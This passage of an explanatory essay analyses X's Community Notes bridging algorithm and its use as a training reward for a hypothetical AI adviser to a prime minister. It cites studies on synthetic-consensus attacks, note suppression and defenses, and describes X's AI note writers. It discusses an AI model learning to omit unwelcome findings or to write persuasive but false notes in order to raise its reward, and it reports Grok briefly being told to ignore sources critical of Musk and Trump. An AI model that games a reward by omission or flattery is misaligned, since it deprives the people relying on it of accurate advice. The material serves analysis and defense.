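| 90 opposition raters give 1, as do 6 of 10 government raters | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| All 100 raters give 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

Adding 810 more opposition supporters doesn't change the fares note's score, because the line already reaches 1 on their side. The note reaches the threshold only if six of the ten government supporters approve. This scoring method protects against a partisan majority, but it also gives the few raters on the smaller side great influence, so accounts that imitate them are useful to anyone planning a coordinated attack.

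The penalties matter most when one side doesn't rate at all. If only the ninety opposition supporters rate the fares note, many different lines have a height of 1 at +0.5. The ratings alone therefore cannot determine the height at zero, and the algorithm picks the line with the smallest penalty. If note scores and note positions carried equal penalties, the note score would be about 0.48 and X would display the note. With the actual five-to-one ratio, the score is about 0.27, which is too low for display, so a lack of ratings from the government's supporters doesn't count as agreement.

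### What the rule costs in coverage and time

Most proposed notes never appear. According to *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), the program had collected 1.85 million notes by January 2025. Of these, 7.9% had the status "helpful", 4.0% were "not helpful", and 88.1% still needed more ratings. Although 59.7% of all individual ratings were "helpful", few notes won approval from both sides.

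Some of the waiting notes had very few raters. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, excluded those by counting only notes with at least five ratings, and still found that X had published just 10.85% of the remaining notes by June 2026. The rate was 27.2% for notes about scams and fraud, but 9.0% for COVID-19 and vaccines, 7.4% for elections and 6.7% for immigration. Their keyword sorting assigned only about a fifth of the notes to a subject. They also cite Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's study of 13 countries, which found that the system leaves too much polarizing content without notes around elections.

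A shortage of raters can keep a note from being published, just as disagreement can. Notes in Greek script had a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes, and X published 7.76% of the Greek notes. When Andreou and Sirivianos adjusted for the number of ratings, the Greek publication rate rose to 11.68%, about the same as the overall rate. The most active tenth of raters supplied 61.5% of ratings.

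Displayed notes also often arrive late. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, cite research showing that only about 13% of posts with a proposed note ever display one, and that it appears 26 hours after the post on average. Reposting has a half-life of about six hours. If it keeps halving at that rate, roughly 95% of a post's reposts happen within 26 hours. A public comment published by the Oversight Board (2025), the body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, reports that criticism of such delays led X to announce a pilot of a new scoring method in November 2025.

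A day's delay would hardly matter to a developer who retrains the prime minister's adviser once a month, but the missing scores would matter much more. If the developer treated unresolved drafts as failures, the adviser would lose reward whenever it raised a contested subject. If the developer discarded them, the adviser would learn mainly from subjects on which the parties already agree, which probably don't include the railway's finances.

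### What happens after a note appears

The agreement that gets a note displayed may not last. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) studied 437,396 notes and about 35 million ratings from late 2022 to mid-2024. X displayed 43,782 of these notes, and 30.2% of those later lost their "helpful" status and disappeared.

Notes on political posts had about 18% higher odds of disappearing than notes on other posts. The odds were about 17% higher for notes on health posts and about 20% lower for notes on economic posts. Notes on posts from verified accounts had about 22% higher odds of disappearing, and notes on posts from accounts with many followers also disappeared more often. Corrections to influential people thus seem to be among the least stable, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to score advice to a prime minister this way.

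Chuai and colleagues then looked at ratings in the four hours before and after a note first appeared. Displaying a note immediately increased the number of ratings by 39%. The increase was 89% for notes that later disappeared and 17% for notes that stayed up. Contributors with rating histories similar to the note author's became more supportive after display, while contributors with opposed histories became more negative. The opposed contributors supplied only 7.9% of the ratings in this period, but when Chuai and colleagues reran the scoring without those ratings, scores rose most for the notes that had disappeared.

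They conclude that polarized rating, more than poor quality, explains much of the loss. Their better evidence is that opposed contributors turned against notes that linked to high-quality websites, which is hard to explain as a reaction to poor sourcing. They also point out that most ratings after display were favorable. This is weaker evidence because a favorable majority may all share one viewpoint, which is why bridging scores exist. Removing the people most likely to object would also raise the score of a bad note. The data cannot distinguish sincere disagreement from coordination. Some losses may also come from chance, because a note that crosses the threshold after a few lucky ratings will tend to fall back as more arrive.

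A developer would therefore do better to wait before using a score. Training on the scores notes have when they are first displayed would reward some drafts for agreement that later collapses, as it did for three in ten displayed notes on X.

### Are displayed notes accurate?

Twitter tested the first bridging algorithm in survey experiments that showed some of its users a misleading post alone and others the same post with a note. In the April 2022 survey of 15,935 users, notes with high bridging scores made people about 26% less likely to agree with the post. An earlier survey had found a 41% reduction for bridging notes and 22% for notes chosen by the old 84% rule. The 41% figure is probably too high, since Twitter had used that survey to choose among several algorithms. Bridging notes also narrowed the partisan gap in helpfulness ratings. Republicans rated them about 10 percentage points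 more helpful than notes from simpler rules, and Democrats about 3 points more helpful.

These surveys measured persuasion and perceived helpfulness, and a convincing false note could do well on both. Direct evidence on accuracy covers fewer subjects. Chuai and colleagues describe the algorithm as effective at selecting accurate notes, citing a 2024 study in *JAMA* of notes about COVID-19 vaccines. Researchers can check vaccine claims against a large scientific literature. They can't check a forecast of railway fares that way, so the vaccine result may not apply to it. Andreou and Sirivianos cite one study in which small, politically balanced crowds matched professional fact-checkers on political news, and another in which crowds' credibility ratings were closer to journalists' than to scientists'. The railway briefing depends on the more technical kind of judgment.

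Bertani and colleagues tested whether the switch to bridging improved the quality of notes. Ten evaluators judged the helpfulness of 160 notes, half from before the switch and half from after. The later notes scored higher on average (28.8 versus 15.5), but the difference was not statistically significant. Their paper still describes the switch as associated with more helpful notes, a stronger claim than this test supports.

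Accurate notes also go undisplayed. *Community Notes* (Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo, 2025) cites a report on election misinformation by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which found that 74% of the accurate notes it examined didn't win enough agreement to be displayed. A displayed note is probably accurate, at least on the subjects researchers have checked, but readers can infer very little about whether a note is true from the fact that it isn't displayed.

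### When agreement and truth come apart

In *Bridging Systems* (2023), Aviv Ovadya and Luke Thorburn make the general case for bridging. They argue that platforms which rank posts by engagement tend to reward divisive material, and that ranking by approval across divides would instead favor material that builds understanding and trust between opponents. They apply the idea to public consultation and governance as well as social media. Polis, an online consultation tool, already works along these lines. It groups participants with similar opinions and promotes statements that all the groups support. The case for bridging rests mainly on reducing destructive conflict rather than on accuracy, and a reassuring falsehood might reduce conflict as well as a true statement would.

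There is still good reason to expect some connection between agreement and truth. Government supporters want the railway to look profitable, and opposition supporters want it to look wasteful. If both call a briefing helpful, good evidence is a more likely explanation than wishful thinking on one side. Andreou and Sirivianos cite a study in which a link to an outside source more than doubled the odds that raters judged a note helpful, while links to strongly biased sources on either side reduced those odds. The inference from agreement to truth works only if the two sides make different mistakes.

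The table below gives invented approval rates for five claims in a briefing. As in the worked example, each score is the average of the two sides' approval rates minus a global average of 0.4.

| Claim | Correct? | Opposition raters who approve | Government raters who approve | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cost estimate leaves out sales tax | Yes | 95% | 85% | 0.50 |
| Fares will cover about half the cost | Yes | 95% | 15% | 0.15 |
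| Both parties' pension promises are unaffordable | Yes | 20% | 20% | −0.20 |
| Government borrowing will stay cheap for ten years | No | 80% | 90% | 0.45 |
| The opposition's bus plan would bankrupt the regions | No | 5% | 85% | 0.05 |

The tax claim is true, and it passes because both sides accept it. The bus claim is partisan and false, and the algorithm blocks it as intended. But the fares finding gets nearly the same score as the bus claim, because the calculation contains no information about which side is right. The claim about cheap borrowing passes because both parties have built their budgets on it. The pension warning gets the lowest score in the table, below the −0.08 threshold for "not helpful", although it may be the claim the prime minister is least likely to hear from anyone in politics.

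Shared errors seem quite possible among real contributors. *Trust the crowd* cites research suggesting that people who fact-check on X are mostly heavy users who read widely and follow partisan outlets on several sides, so they may have more in common with each other than with the general public. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) reports that contributors often rely on professional fact-checkers when writing notes. If those fact-checkers make a mistake, contributors in both camps may repeat it.

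The program's incentives could add to the problem. Bertani and colleagues explain that new contributors must earn the right to write notes by giving ratings that match the eventual consensus. This gives them a reason to predict how others will rate. The 66% filter in the 2022 version had a similar effect, because an economist who kept rejecting popular but mistaken claims about borrowing could have lost all influence over the final scores.

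Raters seem to respond to the scoring rule. Bertani and colleagues compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors from before and after the switch to bridging. Contributors' positions became less sharply divided into two camps, even among people who were active in both periods. Yet the share of negative interactions between contributors rose from 32% to 39%. The researchers suggest that newcomers may have found it easier to earn their status by pointing out an obvious flaw than by checking that a note's sources supported it. The study had no control group, so other changes on the platform may also have contributed.

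X's algorithm also places every rater on a single line, though real disagreements may have several dimensions. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and found that giving each rater and note a position on a second line improved predictions of ratings held back from the fit. The first line resembled the political divide between left and right. They interpret the second as trust in institutions, though they did not measure trust directly. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided left from right, X published 71.5% of those that were also least divisive on the second line, but only 11.7% of those most divisive on it.

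These notes still scored low in the refitted model, so adding that line would not be enough to rescue them. But it would show a developer what kind of disagreement had kept their scores low. In the railway case, some members of both parties may reject the fares finding because they distrust the transport ministry's forecasts. The one-line model would record only that the note had weak appeal, not that people who trust the ministry gave it strong support.

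### Scoring the prime minister's briefing

A bridging score would work best for advice that embarrasses the prime minister personally without hurting the governing party. Suppose the prime minister has misread a clause in the construction contract. Party members have little reason to defend the misreading, and the opposition will be happy to see it corrected. The bridging score would then reward the adviser for a correction that the prime minister's own morning scores would have punished. Warnings about fraud by a contractor would probably score well too, since notes about scams have a high publication rate.

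The fares finding is harder because the whole party has committed itself to the railway. Training compares drafts, so its effect depends on the alternatives. Suppose that 95% of opposition raters and 15% of government raters approve of the candid draft, for a height of 0.55 at position zero, while 10% of opposition raters and 90% of government raters approve of the flattering draft, for a height of 0.50. With the training formula from the first section and β = 1, the candid draft's lead of only 0.05 would reduce the share of flattering drafts from 30% to about 29%.

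A third draft might describe the route and the timetable accurately but leave out the fares. If 70% of opposition raters and 80% of government raters approve, the draft's height is 0.75, well ahead of both other drafts. Training on the bridging score alone would teach the adviser to omit the finding about fares, leaving the prime minister no better informed than flattery would. Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo make the related point that bridging algorithms do not address bias by omission. A developer could reduce the problem by giving raters the transport ministry's files and asking whether the briefing reports the expected fare income, although the choice of files and questions is also a capture point.

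The briefing would also have far fewer raters than X does. Andreou and Sirivianos still had more than a million raters after discarding those with fewer than ten ratings. Perhaps forty people might be allowed to read a confidential briefing, and their positions would be uncertain until they had rated many briefings.

Whoever chose the forty would also influence which disagreement the algorithm treated as the main one. If the prime minister's office picked them all from two rival factions of the governing party, the algorithm would place the factions on opposite sides of zero. A flattering briefing that pleased both factions would then earn a high bridging score, even if no one in the opposition had read it.

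## Attempts to manipulate Community Notes, from below and from above

The prime minister's office might also fool a bridging score by having its supporters pose as opponents, even if it doesn't choose the panel. The algorithm infers raters' positions only from their past ratings, so a government supporter who rates like an opposition supporter for long enough will look like one. A group of accounts with opposed rating histories can then approve the same note, creating apparent agreement, called synthetic consensus, that the algorithm counts as agreement across a divide.

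A small change to the railway example shows how much difference the disguise makes. Twenty opposition and twenty government raters approve the two briefings at the rates given earlier, and the candid briefing leads 0.55 to 0.50. Five loyalists then join the panel, and all approve the flattering briefing and reject the candid one. Each figure below is the height of the fitted line at position zero, ignoring leniency and penalties.

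| Panel | Candid briefing | Flattering briefing |
|---|---|---|
| Original forty raters | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| With five open loyalists on the government side | 0.535 | 0.51 |
| With five loyalists posing as opposition raters | 0.455 | 0.59 |

As open supporters, the five barely matter, because the algorithm already expects the government side to like flattery. In disguise, they reverse the result.

Selvam and colleagues tested how effective such disguises could be on X, working only in simulation with the published code and ratings. Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes as employees of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, so they know the system well but also have a stake in its reputation. Their 100 simulated accounts reached positions from −0.4 to +0.4, enough to imitate both sides. The team then estimated how many extra ratings would lift each note to the display threshold of 0.40,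 using only notes less than two weeks old because X locks the status of older ones.

| Note's score before the attack | Liftable with fewer than ten ratings, using positions reached in the simulation | Liftable with fewer than ten ratings, using the full range of real positions |
|---|---|---|
| Below −0.05 ("not helpful") | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Below 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Below 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
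| Below 0.40 (all notes under the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The 10.7% figure in the paper's abstract assumes that attackers can occupy any position that real raters hold. It falls to 7.0% if attackers are limited to the positions that the simulated accounts reached. Notes that had nearly passed were most at risk, and notes that raters had clearly rejected were safe.

The calculation also showed that a "not helpful" rating can occasionally raise a note's score. If all the existing raters are on one side and approve, a disapproving rater further out on the same side tilts the fitted line and raises its height at position zero. Anyone watching for manipulation would therefore have to check for suspicious "not helpful" ratings as well as suspicious praise.

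Selvam and colleagues estimate that lifting one note costs about $30, which covers ten accounts at $3 a month and ten ratings at 5 cents each. This is the cost of beating the core formula, and X has other safeguards. It searches for accounts whose ratings are suspiciously correlated, and can discard those ratings. It recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. It also requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of zero, although an attacker who already has accounts on both sides can easily meet this requirement. Attackers could spread the cost by using the same accounts on many notes, but the repeated pattern would make them easier to catch.

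The model also leaves out honest raters, who may quickly vote down a bad note once X displays it. The note could still do damage on X if it stays up for a few hours, but such brief manipulation is less of a risk for a developer who waits before training on a score.

### Asking a random sample

Selvam and colleagues also describe a filter that X has added to the live system as a defense. Contributors often rate notes they happen to see, but X also solicits ratings through notifications and a "Needs Your Help" feed. The filter recalculates each note's score using only the solicited ratings. If this score differs too much from the score based on all ratings, X doesn't display the note.

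The defense works because attackers can choose which note to rate but not whom X asks. Suppose X asks a random 1% of contributors about each note. An attacker with ten accounts would have none in the sample about 90% of the time. To expect ten accounts in the sample, the attacker would need a thousand, which would cost about $3,000 a month at the same prices. Honest contributors can still rate whatever they like. The 1% rate is Selvam and colleagues' illustration. A smaller sample would make attacks more expensive, but it would also make the check noisier, so X would hold back more good notes by chance.

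This protects a confidential panel of forty people much less. Asking half of them about each briefing only doubles the number of impostors the prime minister needs. A developer could do better by clearing several hundred people to read briefings and drawing a different group each time. The prime minister's office would then have a reason to try to control the draw.

As Selvam and colleagues describe it, the filter can only withhold notes, so it cannot protect an accurate note that attackers want to hide.

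### Hiding notes takes less effort

In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) used simulated raters to study the suppression of helpful notes. They generated 1.84 million ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters, matched the pattern of activity to X's, and ran the published algorithm on them. Because they had assigned each note a true level of helpfulness, they could count the helpful notes that the algorithm failed to display. Even when every rater was honest, the algorithm hid roughly 40% or more of the helpful notes in most of the settings they tried.

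They then added raters who marked down helpful notes from one political side and otherwise behaved normally. When these raters made up about 20% of the total, the algorithm hid every helpful note they targeted. The share of targeted notes shown fell from about 20% to about 1%, while notes from the other side were unaffected. Polarization made the attack easier, as did honest raters' tendency to rate mainly one side's notes. Depending on these conditions, attackers had to make up 5% to 19% of raters to hide 90% of the helpful notes they targeted.

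The system failed when about 12% of raters marked down every helpful note, without coordinating or favoring a side. When there were fewer of them, X's filter for raters who often contradict the final results caught them. Above 12%, they had changed so many results that their ratings no longer looked unusual.

Five percent of X's raters would be nearly 58,000 accounts, more than most campaigns could gather. But the simulated attackers were spread at random across the notes, whereas a real group can concentrate on a few. Truong and colleagues also had to make assumptions about the way honest people rate notes, and their simulated raters differed along only one political dimension.

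During Britain's 2024 general election, a much smaller group of five accounts tried to protect 84 posts by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and by other accounts tied to the Conservative Party, according to Indicator, a publication that investigates manipulation online. The five often wrote "No Note Needed" notes under these posts, sometimes in identical words, and voted against 97% of the corrective notes. Two of them were active almost exclusively during the election. Notes on the 84 posts lost their "helpful" status more often than usual.

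Indicator could not establish who ran the accounts and describes the episode as possibly the first documented case of systematic political manipulation of Community Notes. The five accounts sometimes had a valid objection, and some notes stayed up despite their opposition. Notes on political posts disappear more often than other notes, and ordinary Conservative supporters may have voted against the same notes. The evidence that the five accounts acted together is therefore stronger than the evidence that they caused the notes to disappear.

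The scoring formula makes it plausible that five accounts could affect whether a note is displayed. In the earlier example, the fares note reached the display threshold of 0.40 when all ninety opposition raters and six of the ten government raters approved. If five more government supporters reject it, approval on that side drops from 60% to 40%, and the score falls to 0.30. Bringing the score back to the threshold would then take approval from eight more government supporters. The five don't have to disguise themselves, because the bridging formula gives the smaller side something close to the veto that a group has under the minimum rule.

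Even without an organized campaign, a few people supply much of the rating. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* covers 184 million ratings by about 1.3 million people. The researchers estimated each rater's leaning from whose posts the rater defended, using notes on posts by American Democrats and Republicans. The most active tenth of raters were more sharply divided than the rest and leaned Republican overall. Raters also rated notes on the same politicians and commentators repeatedly, more than chance would predict, so the same few people might regularly rate the notes on a prime minister's posts.

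The researchers reran X's algorithm without the ten most active raters. Of 152,565 displayed notes, 4,587 (3%) were no longer displayed, and 7,768 notes lost their "not helpful" status. This doesn't mean that the ten were manipulating anything. The researchers did not compare the result with removing the same number of ratings at random, so some of the change may come from having less data. They also switched off the lock that normally freezes a note's status after two weeks. But if ten people who aren't necessarily trying to influence the system can change thousands of results, a group that is trying might need very few members.

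### Giving better raters more weight

One possible response is to give less weight to raters who contribute little information. In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) proposed multiplying the note score in X's equation by a number for each rater, called the rater's sensitivity. Sensitivity starts at 1 for everyone, which gives the current formula. It rises for raters whose judgments follow the note scores after the algorithm accounts for leniency and viewpoint, and falls for other raters. Someone who always votes with one side, or calls everything helpful, ends up with a low sensitivity and has less influence on note scores.

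Goyal and colleagues tried this on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. They replaced the ratings of up to 100,000 people with partisan, random or uniformly favorable ones. On average, the sensitivity of these manipulated raters fell to between 0.48 and 0.62, while honest raters' sensitivity stayed at 1 or slightly above. The new formula also needed 26–40% fewer ratings to reach the same accuracy as the old one on heavily rated notes. However, they measured accuracy by closeness to each formula's own later score, so a formula that settled quickly on a wrong score would also have done well.

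Coordinated attacks were harder to resist. The researchers formed 100 groups of existing raters with established records and had each group give 0 to good notes from the other side. The attacked scores moved 8% to 39% less than under the current formula, by a measure based on squared changes. This reduction is useful, but most of the damage remained. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could rate honestly for a long time to gain influence and then use it against a few targets. A large enough group could also shift the note scores, which the formula uses to measure every rater's sensitivity.

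Like the 66% filter in the 2022 version, the proposal could penalize raters who are right when both sides are wrong. Goyal and colleagues expect that an expert who spots a flaw others missed will regain influence once the consensus catches up, but on some subjects that may never happen.

Someone chooses the formula that produces the weights. Goyal and colleagues point out that a developer can adjust the penalties for poor ratings and decide whether newcomers start with full influence or have to earn it. X already has this kind of power. Its documentation describes giving more weight to contributors who are good at predicting which notes people with different views will find helpful.

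Small differences in weight can decide a close result. Suppose the panel has its original forty members and no impostors. Two opposition members approve the flattering briefing, and one of them rejects the candid one. If both members' ratings count twice, the flattering briefing leads by 0.54 to 0.53. Doubling is a larger adjustment than the proposed formula would usually make. In Goyal and colleagues' data, a rater at the 99th percentile counted 1.45 times as much as under the current formula. But a prime minister who could set the weights directly could get this result without recruiting or disguising anyone.

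### What the owner changed

On February 20, 2025, Elon Musk, who owns X, complained that Community Notes was "increasingly being gamed by governments & legacy media" and said he was "Working to fix this". This followed a dispute over the popularity of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. The Washington Examiner's *Musk accuses governments of manipulating X Community Notes* (2025) recounts that President Trump had put Zelensky's approval at 4%, and that a note had cited a poll that put it at 57%. Musk argued that the poll was not credible because Zelensky controlled it.

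Musk offered no evidence of manipulation, according to *Will Elon Musk Break with Community Notes?* (2025), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review. The journal's researchers found notes on at least five of his posts from the week of February 16 to 23, but only two were still visible when the article appeared on February 27. This hints at interference, but five notes are too few to show it in a system where displayed notes often disappear.

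Two incidents gave some reason to take the promise of a fix seriously. In 2023, X's engineers reportedly changed the code to boost Musk's posts after one of his posts about the Super Bowl drew fewer views than one by President Biden (Fortune, 2025). In the same month as Musk's complaint, xAI's chatbot Grok 3 was briefly instructed to ignore sources that mentioned Musk or Trump spreading misinformation. Users could see the instruction because Grok displayed its reasoning. According to CJR, xAI's head of engineering blamed an employee for making the change without asking and said the team had undone it.

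In May 2025, X extended its detection of coordinated contributors, the clearest relevant change to Community Notes. BetaNews' *X uses ‘robustness update’ to improve its flawed Community Notes system* (2025) reports that the algorithm began looking for coordination between people who write notes and people who rate them. According to X's announcement, as quoted by Social Media Today, when the algorithm finds abnormal correlations, it stops the ratings involved from helping a note reach "helpful" status. The quoted wording doesn't single out governments or news organizations, and there is no clear evidence that the update was the fix Musk had promised. The update also addresses coordinated efforts to promote notes, whereas the British accounts were trying to get notes taken down.

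The basic rule seems to have stayed the same. When Selvam and colleagues described the system in 2026, a note still needed support from both sides, the typical threshold was 0.40, and X placed each rater on a single line. X also kept publishing the ratings, and the study of hyperactive raters uses data up to December 2, 2025.

The results did change, but Musk's complaint does not explain the change well. Truong and colleagues report that the share of notes rated "helpful" fell from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025, but the March 2024 peak came eleven months before he complained. A bigger change followed after X decided in July 2025 to let people submit notes written by AI. Indicator found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. Contributors' ratings still determine which of these notes appear.

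None of this shows that Musk tilted the algorithm toward his own views, but he has the power to try. Outsiders can suggest changes to the code, but X decides which to adopt, and it states in its notes for outside programmers that it is more likely to accept edits to the documentation. Bridging makes it harder for one political side to control the scores, but it doesn't limit the company that calculates them.

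### What open code and data can reveal

X's main concession to outsiders is letting them check its work. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) explains that any registered user can access the ratings and that the code has an open-source license. According to X's *Open-source code*, running the code on the published data reproduces the live system's scores and statuses. If X secretly hid a note about Musk that had enough support, the note should still get a passing score from the published ratings, and outsiders could see the mismatch. They could also see an exemption for his posts in the code, if X published the version it really used.

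Some forms of tampering would be much harder to see. If X deleted ratings before releasing the data, the published ratings could still match the published result perfectly. X could also suspend contributors or change who is allowed to join. The study of hyperactive raters notes that outsiders can't reproduce every detail of the live system, such as the timing of updates, so a small mismatch may have an innocent cause. Detecting a change also doesn't undo it. X could stop publishing ratings, and outsiders would then have the old code but no new data to run it on.

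Openness also helps attackers. In their simulation, Selvam and colleagues used the published ratings to estimate how the algorithm would place notes and accounts, and they put the cost of this step at close to zero. X delays the data by 48 hours, so attackers can't watch scores in real time, but they can still study years of earlier ratings. The researchers see no way to make this step much more expensive without reducing openness.

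Secrecy would probably hurt honest investigators more than manipulators. The British accounts could vote against notes without studying any data, and anyone can guess that rating like the opposition makes an account look like the opposition. But outsiders would struggle to detect a pattern across thousands of notes without the records. Truong and colleagues chose X's algorithm because Meta and TikTok gave researchers no access to their data or algorithms. Nobody outside those companies can easily tell whether manipulation is worse on their platforms than on X.

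The prime minister's panel could not fully copy X's approach. Publishing the ratings with the briefings would reveal secrets, and publishing the raters' names would show the prime minister whom to punish. The developer could instead give the complete records to an independent auditor. The auditor would rerun the scoring, report publicly whether the results matched, and keep the names from the prime minister's office. This auditor could catch an altered weight or a missing rating, as long as the prime minister could not choose or dismiss the auditor.

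## X's Community Writer: an AI trained on ratings from opposed users

A bridging score is harder to use as a reward for training an adviser than as a way to choose which notes to display, because the AI will learn to do whatever raises the score. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposed using the score as a reward. Three of the paper's nine authors worked on Community Notes at X, and X now runs a note-writing system that seems to be the closest deployed example.

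The method, reinforcement learning from community feedback, uses a reward model to predict how several kinds of raters would judge a draft note. The developer puts these predicted ratings into the Community Notes formula to get a predicted note score, then trains the writing model to produce drafts that score higher.

Suppose a writing model is choosing among three notes for the prime minister's post about the railway. As before, each note's score is the average of the two sides' ratings minus a global average of 0.4.

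| Draft note | Predicted rating, opposition side | Predicted rating, government side | Predicted note score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fares will cover about half the cost." | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| "Fares will cover about half the cost. The government expects wider economic benefits to justify the rest." | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.325 |
| "Whether the railway pays for itself depends on future passenger numbers." | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.40 |

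The second draft shows what the method could do well, because it keeps the finding on fares and wins over many government supporters with one fair sentence about the government's reasoning. But the third draft, like the earlier briefing that left out the fares, scores highest. Li and colleagues expect a model that only maximizes the predicted score to settle quickly on safe, bland notes. They suggest also rewarding notes that try a new style or framing.

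The method also adds a point where someone could take control of the signal. The reward is based on predictions of how raters would respond, so whoever trains the reward model decides how a typical opposition supporter is assumed to respond. Real raters can object only to the notes they are shown.

### How the system works

*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes X's own AI writer, the Community Writer, as it operated in June 2026. All six authors work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). The system follows posts that users have flagged, either directly by requesting a note or indirectly, for example by asking Grok whether a post is true. It then works in four stages.

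1. A model predicts whether the post will end up with a displayed note. The system drops most of the unpromising posts.
2. Two versions of Grok research the post and draft up to three notes each, or decline to write one. The first is Grok 4.20 with a detailed prompt. The second, CN Grok, has had extra training on Community Notes data.
3. A classifier called ClaimOpinion picks each version's best draft, and other models reject drafts that seem unlikely to be displayed. One of these is another specially trained Grok, which predicts whether raters will find the note helpful. Another looks for mistakes that recent failed notes made. A third compares screenshots of the note's sources with any images or video in the post.
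4. After submission, a deletion model checks the incoming ratings every 60 seconds and withdraws notes that will probably fail, sometimes after only three ratings. It takes into account which side the ratings came from.

The filters discard far more posts than the raters do. Over four weeks, the largest feed supplied about 683,000 posts. The first model passed 117,000 of them, and the two Groks drafted notes for 77,000. The system submitted notes on about 9,000 posts, 946 of which ended up with a displayed note. Many of the discarded posts probably needed no correction, since one user's doubt was enough to put a post in this feed. However, the first model also removed about a quarter of the feed's posts for which X displayed a note by a human contributor.

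Less is known about the training. Miller and colleagues write that CN Grok's training used "inputs about what people previously found helpful" and aimed to improve its research, judgment and presentation. They do not say what the reward was, whether the training used reinforcement learning, or whether approval from opposed raters counted for more than approval from a like-minded majority. SpaceXAI has published the prompts for both Groks and the training code for the post filter and the deletion model, so outsiders can examine those parts.

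The system could submit notes from both Groks on a random tenth of posts, which would have allowed a clean comparison between them. But Miller and colleagues evaluate only the system as a whole, so their results don't separate the effect of the special training from the effect of discarding weak drafts.

### What the results measure

From June 2 to 29, 2026, the Community Writer wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of the notes that X displayed, while receiving 22% of contributors' ratings. That works out to almost four times as many displayed notes per rating as all other writers combined, partly because the deletion model withdraws failing notes before they attract many ratings.

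Before this system's details were public, Li and Bakker (2026), who had both worked on the 2025 proposal, field-tested their own AI writer. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* reports that it posted 1,614 notes on X between November 2025 and January 2026. They compared these with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people. Their writer used existing models, Grok-4-fast for research and GPT-5-mini for writing the notes.

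Raters preferred the AI notes on average, but the size of the preference depended on their position. On a rating scale from 0 to 1, the fitted advantage at rater position *x* was

AI advantage = 0.104 − 0.087*x* − 0.190*x*²

where negative positions correspond to the political left and positive ones to the right. The advantage is about 0.10 both for centrists and for raters at −0.5, but only 0.01 at +0.5. It disappears at about +0.55 on the right and −1.0 on the left. The AI notes thus had broad appeal without persuading the most partisan raters, particularly on the right.

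When Li and Bakker kept only raters who had judged every note on a post, AI notes scored modestly higher than human notes, averaging 0.21 compared with 0.18. But in the full data, X displayed a smaller share of the AI notes, 13.1% compared with 18.0% of the human notes. AI writers had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, so their notes usually appeared later and collected fewer ratings, which probably explains the lower share.

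*AI Writers on Community Notes*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, reports the opposite pattern across the whole platform. From September 2025 to March 2026, X displayed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes. These figures cover notes on any post, including obscure posts whose notes few people rated. Li and Bakker compared AI and human notes on the same posts, which is better evidence about the notes themselves.

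Their test also gives a rough baseline for the Community Writer. General-purpose models with careful prompts and a few filters could already please raters on both sides, so CN Grok's training may explain the June results only in part.

### Notes that persuade without being accurate

Li and colleagues warned in their proposal that a model trained to raise helpfulness scores might become good at writing convincing but false notes. Raters could still prefer true notes to false ones but be less able to keep the false ones out.

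Suppose that 10% of a writer's drafts are false. True drafts have an average note score of 0.30 and false ones 0.20, and scores in both groups vary around the average with a standard deviation of 0.10. Training then gives every draft a more appealing style, which raises its score by 0.15 whether it is true or false. For every 1,000 drafts, the results would be:

| | True notes displayed | False notes displayed | False share of displayed notes |
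|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 143 | 2 | 1.6% |
| After training | 622 | 31 | 4.7% |

Readers would benefit from seeing four times as many true notes. But the share of displayed notes that are false would triple, because the display threshold of 0.40, which was strict for the old drafts, is lenient for the new ones. X could restore the old standard by raising the threshold, if it knew that style had caused the increase. Li and colleagues suggest adjusting the scoring formula for AI notes in roughly this way.

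The field test gives some reason for concern. Raters more often credited the AI notes with good sources and unbiased language, but among the less favorable ratings, they marked AI and human notes "incorrect" about equally often (24.0% and 22.6%, a difference that chance could explain). So the AI notes' advantage seems to have come more from sourcing and tone than from fewer perceived errors. Better sources should still help accuracy somewhat. The sources cited in AI notes averaged 3.5 for factual reporting on a 0-to-5 scale, compared with 3.2 for those in human notes, although only 58% of the links in AI notes and 38% of those in human notes led to rated sites.

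Evidence that doesn't depend on raters is scarce. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) reports that researchers at the Tow Center found many AI notes that were inaccurate or missed crucial context. One proposed note stated that Donald Trump's presidency had ended in January 2021, although he was in his second term. Contributors kept that note from being displayed.

Another error did damage even though the note containing it was never approved for display. In October 2025, an AI account claimed that a new MSNBC video of a protest in Boston dated from 2017. Screenshots of the note spread, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post that he later deleted. The account had 174 notes rated helpful, compared with 105 for the most successful human, according to Indicator's *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes*.

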